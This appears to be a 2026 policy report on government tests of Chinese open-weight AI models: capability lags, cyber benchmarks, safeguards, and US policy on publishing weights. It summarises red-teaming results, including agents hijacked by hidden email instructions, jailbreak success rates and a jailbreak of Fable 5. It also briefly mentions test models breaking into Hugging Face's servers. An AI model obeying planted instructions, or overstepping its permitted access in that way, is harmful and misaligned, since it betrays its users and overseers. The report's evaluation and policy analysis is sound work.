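The earliest of these assessments came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies, which NIST did not name. CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models don't credit any other American agency.

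*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. CAISI did not yet express the gap in months.

The differences in security were larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker instead of its user. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American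 models.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini was on average 35% cheaper than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. According to the technology site iHLS, CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

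In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI compared it with the three DeepSeek models, GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss on eight benchmarks, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI judged the improvement over DeepSeek V3.1 "modest", especially in cybersecurity and mathematics, though the gains varied by test. Kimi scored the same as V3.1 on one cybersecurity test (40.0%) but well above it on the other (50.5% against 36.7%), and about seven percentage points higher on each mathematics test.

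In the censorship tests, Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Few people had adopted the model. A month after its release, its Hugging Face downloads were a tenth of DeepSeek R1's at the same age and less than a twentieth of gpt-oss's. CAISI published no cost or hijacking results for it.

### Turning scores into months

In 2026 CAISI began to estimate how many months Chinese models lagged behind American ones. It adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of varying difficulty. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

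p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results. It then looks for the date when the best American model had the same ability as the Chinese one.

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in an evaluation published on 1 May. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave the fields equal weight. It estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

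DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months, with V4 Pro performing level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, both about that old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that developers could not easily have trained on. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

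On five of seven benchmarks, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match in price and ability, so the 2025 cost finding did not hold for this model. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the benchmark. The evaluation did not report on hijacking, jailbreaks or political content.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI next assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cybersecurity.

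CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check the setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. The American models took the capability tests through their developers' services, with the filters around the models switched off. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

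| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 did much better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

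GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not report on the model's political content or compare its cost with that of other models.

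On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an assessment of Moonshot's newest model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the institutes tested a hosted version and ran only selected tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code it chose on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

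The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. With only one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes did not estimate a lag in months.

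### British and private estimates

UK AISI also compared open-weight and closed models on its own tests. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The researchers used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. UK AISI gave the simulated-network result less weight because it had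 fewer networks than short tasks.

Outside government, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind in general capability. A later Epoch piece by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

| Tester | Model and skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
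| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general capability | 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

In a more alarming report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's September report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier.

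A five-month lag on one skill is not dramatically different from the other estimates, and the claim came from a competitor. The committee's concern is still understandable, because Mythos Preview had been a large step forward and a lag of months offers little protection if the ability is dangerous. The committee also cited NIST as calling Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI had written this about GLM-5.2 in July, before Kimi K3 overtook it, so the committee was either repeating an old finding or relying on a newer one.

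### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the difference. GLM-5.2 is almost level with GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, where both score close to 100%, but far behind it at rewriting programs. A tester who used mainly easy or widely published questions would find a small gap. Developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, as a related explanation.

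Even within cybersecurity, results vary by task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. The Israeli firm A Security got a similar result in November with newer models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws the firm had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

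A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. But the test did not include Anthropic's models, and the models it did include worked inside the firm's own system of four agents, which may have supplied skills that a model lacked. Finding a planted flaw in a web application is also a different task from building an attack on Chrome, though a company choosing a model to check its website might reasonably care only about finding flaws in web applications.

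Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher when CAISI gave it the instructions that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. UK AISI did not tune its setup for each open-weight model and thought it had slightly underestimated the models' abilities. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' because CAISI uses different instructions, software and limits on how much text a model can process.

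A limit on text also doesn't account for price. UK AISI calculated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs would help if the model sometimes succeeded by luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

Finally, testers mean different things by catching up. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 has caught up if finishing the attack once is enough, but not if it has to finish most of the time. CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, while UK AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The two measures give similar results only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. If an American company released the strongest open-weight model, the lag CAISI measures could stay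 the same while the gap between open and closed models shrank.

All these estimates describe past progress. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

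### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests that it has already learned how to carry out. This training is often cheap to undo. The House committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing time.

In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and UK AISI tried to keep models from learning the dangerous knowledge in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained language models from scratch on the rest. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject but had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after training.

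Homeland Security's 2024 proposal to keep sensitive biological data from developers needed this kind of test. The results were encouraging but did not settle how much withholding the data would harm legitimate biology.

Filtering has other limits. The models were small compared with the frontier models of 2026, and they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. An attacker with enough suitable data and computing power could also train them further. Filtering probably works best for specialised facts. Removing hacking ability without harming ordinary programming would be much harder, because both rely on understanding how software works and fails.

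There is little public evidence that leading developers have adopted the idea. CAISI did not report whether Z.ai had filtered GLM-5.2's training data. It found that the model answered many sensitive biology questions, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding does not show whether the data was filtered. UK AISI has continued to study open-weight safety and has outlined problems for researchers to solve in training, safeguarding, auditing and access. It concluded in July 2026 that no existing approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

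### Later changes and different hosts

Tests at release cannot show what a model will do after users have modified it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place but not with them removed. It acknowledged that its results therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Fine-tuning can also improve a model's skills, so the capability scores could become too low.

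Tests at release are still useful because they provide a baseline soon after the weights appear, and agencies can repeat them on popular modified versions. CAISI could also fine-tune a model itself before publishing, which is why it wanted direct use of a host's processors. It would have to choose carefully, though, since users may produce thousands of versions of a popular model.

Hosted and downloaded copies can also behave differently. A hosting company may add filters, compress the weights or change the default instructions. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the weights. It found that some refusal rates reflected the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's, and that some other behaviours changed several-fold between two configurations.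 The audit is weaker evidence than a government test, but the group published its logs and settings so that others could check them.

The difference matters less for capability, because CAISI could confirm its setup against the developer's published scores. For safeguards, the right version to test depends on the user. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers gets no outside filters unless it adds them. CAISI's results describe that case well but are a poorer guide for a customer of a commercial host. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that European Union agencies have started evaluating Chinese open-weight models on their own secure systems. The agencies should learn more about their own use from these tests than from tests run elsewhere.

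### A tester with a mandate to assess rivals

NIST says CAISI's duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems and working for American dominance of international standards. A body with that mandate may choose comparisons that favor American models. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

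One weakness in the comparisons does favour American models. The American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests were all closed, and CAISI tested them with their developers' filters switched on. GLM-5.2 had no such filters. This setup reflects how people would use the models, but it makes it hard to tell whether Chinese developers take less care or open-weight models are harder to protect. Including an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would help to separate these explanations.

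CAISI has also published findings awkward for American companies, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. It described its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote American technology, also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The two institutes work together and share some testing software, so their agreement is not completely independent, but it is good evidence that CAISI did not invent or greatly exaggerate the gap in cybersecurity.

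Lutnick's language is a poor guide to the measurements. The finding that V4 Pro was eight months behind does not show that using it is dangerous, because the danger depends on the task and on how the user protects the system.

### Biology and chemistry

Government agencies have published far more about hacking than about biological or chemical weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 used private questions and measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail. UK AISI's study of open-weight models covered only cybersecurity, and the agency's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives chemistry and biology results for models in aggregate. FedScoop's account of DualChem, the chemistry benchmark CAISI developed with Scale, does not separate open-weight from closed models either.

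Outside government, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, above the human average of 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). R1 dates from January 2025, so newer open-weight models may do considerably better. But like the DualChem scores, this score does not measure how much a model helps a novice.

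Governments could publish an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models in biology or chemistry, as they do for hacking, without revealing any secret test questions. That would give hospitals and public health agencies an estimate of how much time there is to make policy in their field.

### From capability to harm

The tests establish that open-weight models can now do some work that used to require a skilled attacker. Kimi K3's one complete run on The Last Ones shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help, once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. Unlike some real networks, the simulation had no staff watching for intruders and no software that blocked suspicious actions, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

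None of the tests measures marginal risk in full. They compare models with one another, but not with what a criminal can already do using Metasploit and a search engine. They also leave out how many attackers would use the model, how much defenders would gain from it, and whether victims would fix the flaws first. CAISI could infer little about the use of Kimi K2 Thinking from its capability, as the low download figures showed.

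The closest thing to evidence of harm comes from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House committee cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, an open-weight model played a part in the attack. To learn whether the model made the attack possible, or only cheaper or faster, investigators would have to reconstruct what it did at each step and determine whether the attacker could have done the same with older tools or a closed model.

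## How do the findings shape policy on open and closed models?

So far, American officials have acted faster on closed models than on open-weight ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two closed models offline three days after their release, because of one jailbreak report. By mid-October the government had not banned any Chinese open-weight model, although its testers had found that some would help build cyberattacks. Officials can order an American company to switch off a closed model at any time, but to keep a dangerous ability out of open-weight models, they have to act before anyone publishes the weights. NTIA's 2024 report sets out a method for deciding when to do so.

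### The options NTIA weighed

NTIA compared three policies for powerful models with published weights.

| Policy | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict publication | Makes it harder to misuse AI to build weapons, and keeps rival countries from building on the models | Hampers safety research, may drive talent and investment abroad, and fails if other countries publish anyway |
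| Monitor, and prepare to act | Gives the government time to hire experts, and allows a response aimed at one risk | Costs the government money, burdens companies (especially small ones), and may require intrusive disclosures |
| Accept or promote openness | Puts the least burden on developers, and helps small businesses and academics | Leaves the government less able to understand the risks, and may make them worse |

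Restriction also had legal and practical problems. Some commenters argued to NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. A rule based on the legal definition of a dual-use model would have missed the image models people use to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, because those models are far too small to meet that definition.

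NTIA chose monitoring because it had too little evidence for either of the other policies. A ban would have cut off much of the research that could show whether one was needed, whereas monitoring left the government free to restrict some models later. But this choice depends on the government doing the monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet track many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Without the staff to do that, the government would in effect be accepting open models.

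### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA divided the work into three steps. In the first, the government collects evidence through its own research, outside studies and audits of models. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models, and to require them where the law allows, especially for models more capable than the best open-weight ones. It also wanted criteria for which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.

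In the second step, officials evaluate the evidence by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and comparing the risks with thresholds set in advance. NTIA listed ten features that could help identify the models to watch, including the computing power used in training, data quality, the number of users, and any skills the model picked up without specific training.

The third step is for the government to act once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. At the extreme, it could forbid a developer to release a model in any form. It could also allow only hosted access, limit the weights to approved users, or make sites such as Hugging Face remove the weights. NTIA thought that existing export law might allow some of these restrictions, but it did not examine the legal authority in detail.

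To connect these steps, NTIA proposed a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each entry would have:

- one or more **indicators**, which can be technical (whether an AI agent can act on systems outside its own) or social (how many people use a certain kind of AI, or how easily they can buy a dangerous material)
- a **threshold** for each indicator
- a set of **prepared responses**.

When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government considers the prepared responses but does not have to use any of them. The portfolio would have supplied much of what GAO found missing from the infrastructure agencies' assessments, which seldom matched remedies to particular risks.

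### A worked example

NTIA's appendix applies the method to the risk that AI models let more people make a weapon. The first indicator is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help. The second is how hard the materials are to get. To measure the first, evaluators could start by red-teaming the best open-weight and closed models. Specialists would then judge how much the models' answers help.

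The grid below shows the responses NTIA listed for each combination. "Models" means restricting certain classes of open-weight and closed models. "Materials" means restricting the ingredients or equipment. "Tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with biological or chemical data, for example.

| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
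|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Materials or tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
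| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose only someone with a doctorate could make the weapon with today's models, and the supplier of a key ingredient records every sale. The grid recommends doing nothing. Then a new model lets someone with a master's degree succeed, so the agency in charge has to consider restricting models or materials. It could require sellers and buyers to hold a licence. That would move the case to the bottom row, where the grid again recommends doing nothing.

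On NTIA's grid, if the next model lets a hobbyist succeed, the only response left is to restrict models. NTIA does not explain why, but presumably the rules on materials are already strict. On this grid, controls on materials can delay restrictions on models but cannot replace them once people with little training can do the work.

To complete the grid, a weapons scientist and a machine-learning specialist would have to find the right column together, and a regulator who knows the suppliers would find the row. The published government tests don't yet provide enough information for this, because they don't measure how much training a user would need to act on a model's answers.

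The grid also leaves out how likely anyone is to try to make the weapon, and what hospitals or researchers would lose if the government restricted a model. NTIA meant the grid only as a demonstration and left the real cases to specialists.

### Closed models as leading indicators

NTIA thought closed models were good leading indicators of what open-weight models would later be able to do, because abilities have usually appeared in closed models first. It suggested comparing the two kinds of model on complex tasks over time to see when an open-weight model was about to catch up.

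GLM-5.2, an open model, matched Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity four months after Opus 4.6 was released. An official who had seen good tests of Opus 4.6 in February could have warned the operators of power and water systems that anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities by the summer.

The warning that closed models provide depends on the government's access to them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part. Secrecy can also limit the warning, since a health agency cannot use a closed model's results to prepare if only a few security officials see them. Closed models will give no warning of an ability that appears first in an open-weight model.

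### How long is the runway?

The time the government has to make policy is the time open-weight models take to catch up with a closed model, plus any time testers have with the closed model before its release. Testing, reaching agreement between agencies and taking legal action use up part of that time.

The lowest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity are four months, or about 17 weeks. No agency has published how long its response takes, but assuming four weeks for testing, four for agreement between the agencies, and eight for legal action, about one week would remain before open models caught up.

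| Case | Weeks available | Testing | Agreement | Legal action | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lag | 17 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Four-month lag, with testing four weeks before release | 21 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Four-month lag, with an emergency order | 17 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Seven-month lag | 30 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Early testing helps, and advance plans like those Mengesha proposed would also help. If such plans cut the time needed to reach agreement from four weeks to one, they would save almost as much time as a month of early access.

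Legal action may take longer than eight weeks. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports but didn't do so until 16 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The delay was partly a political choice, so it doesn't show how fast the department can write a rule. But at that pace, an open-weight model would have the ability more than a year before the rule appeared.

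The government can also move much faster. In June, an order to Anthropic took effect the day the company received it. But Anthropic is an American company that controlled access to its own models. An order to a Chinese developer might have no effect however quickly the government issued it, so in that case the runway is mainly time to prepare defences.

The lag is also an average of past results, and a single open model could catch up sooner. All the figures in the table are for hacking, but the length of the lag matters more in biology and chemistry, where physical defences take longer to put in place.

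### From the Action Plan to the June order

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved policy towards promoting openness. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan assigned NTIA, which had recommended monitoring these models a year earlier, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. It also put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. The plan therefore kept part of the monitoring NTIA had recommended, but did not set thresholds at which the government would consider restricting model weights.

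Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added early access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before their release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before public release. In the order, the White House promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. The order also states that the section on early access does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing models.

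This arrangement suits a closed model because the developer has a secret to protect and can change the release date. The developer can give officials access without losing control of the model, and can fix or withdraw it if they find a problem later.

The order's process for early access works poorly for a foreign developer that publishes weights. Such a developer has little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model, and the order gives the agency no power to require it. If the developer doesn't release the model to trusted partners first, the 30-day period has no clear end point. Without early access, the NSA gets the weights at the same time as everyone else. CAISI and UK AISI were able to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out only because Moonshot chose to offer a hosted version first.

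American open-weight models should fit the order better, since their developers could agree to early testing. But Hess (2026) wrote in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the administration had reportedly exempted these models from its framework. An exemption might help American developers compete with Chinese developers that face no review, but the government would give up early access to the models whose release nobody can reverse. CAISI can still test them under its own voluntary agreements. The exemption's scope is unclear because the framework is unpublished.

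### Why the government suspended two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used a stronger power to forbid foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

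Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. The June order had ruled out a licensing power only under its own section on frontier models, so it did not stop officials from using export law.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

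Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

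If that is right, Amazon's report showed no marginal risk. The jailbreak got past one safeguard, but the user gained nothing that weaker models didn't already offer. Officials may still have worried that a similar method would give access to more dangerous abilities, or they may have had evidence they did not share. Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back online.

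Anthropic trained a new classifier and said it blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests from programmers. The company said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

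Anthropic and several other companies have since begun to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is the jailbreak's marginal risk. CAISI could have compared Fable 5 with other models on this criterion in a few days, and the result might have made the shutdown unnecessary or shown the public why it was needed.

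The suspension also made cooperation with the government less voluntary for American developers. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include working with the government on procedures for future models. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Yet according to thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2*, Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that Trump would never support a formal licensing system. Developers therefore face possible restrictions without published rules for when they apply.

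### Open-weight models after June

Isaac Harris, who runs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told iTnews that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. In July, officials were considering several ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios story, lists limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also looked at adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence.

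Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and more than two dozen companies signed it, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban.

The government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List by 15 October, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Jay Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said that month, after the group's first meeting, that once developers release open models into the "digital atmosphere", people can use them for good or "nefarious" purposes, Asianet Newsable reported. He did not announce any measures on open models. The Force set up committees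 on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, whose work could reduce harm from both open-weight and closed models.

The most recent related action is the chip rule of 16 November. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify who uses their machines. Sellers also need more licences to export advanced chips to five countries where the government fears buyers will pass them on to China. The rule restricts the computing power that developers need for training, and does not mention model weights. If it slows Chinese developers, it could allow more time to prepare for their future models, but it does not affect those they have already published.

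Congress could set firmer rules through the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would give the government an emergency power to shut down models. The newsletter writer thezvi, who had not studied the bill in detail, noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would put a new Commerce Department official, rather than CAISI, in charge of enforcement and would permanently override state laws.

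### The case for restricting weights

The best reason to restrict weights is that published weights cannot be recalled, while some defences take years to develop. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take several years at best. He wanted the government to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

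The main objection to restricting open-weight models is that American law would not reach the Chinese companies that make the leading ones. A ban on using those models would affect American hospitals and startups more than criminals, who would ignore it. NTIA also warned that how well restrictions work depends heavily on whether other countries adopt similar ones. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is probably one, since every developer of a large model needs them.

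A laboratory trial could change minds on both sides. The National Institutes of Health or an Energy Department laboratory could repeat Zhang and colleagues' comparison of novices, this time using an open-weight model and real laboratory work. The novices would carry out a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. If the model made little difference to the physical work, the case for restricting weights on biological grounds would be much weaker. If many more of the novices with the model succeeded, supporters of openness would have to explain why the benefits of openness outweigh that risk.

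### The case for publishing more

Supporters of open models cite competition, privacy, research and security. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff tried to use a commercial model in their response, but its safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Indian Express. Defenders often have to study malicious code, and safeguards can misclassify this as an attempt to write it.

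Some supporters of open models want the United States to publish more weights because developers will otherwise build on Chinese ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) called for the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

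The strongest objection to releasing weights is that attackers get the same weights as defenders and may gain more from them. Amodei rejected the claim in Huang's letter that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Better American releases could also narrow the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, leaving less time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute's condition that models pass a test before release would reduce this danger, but only if the testers can measure marginal risk well.

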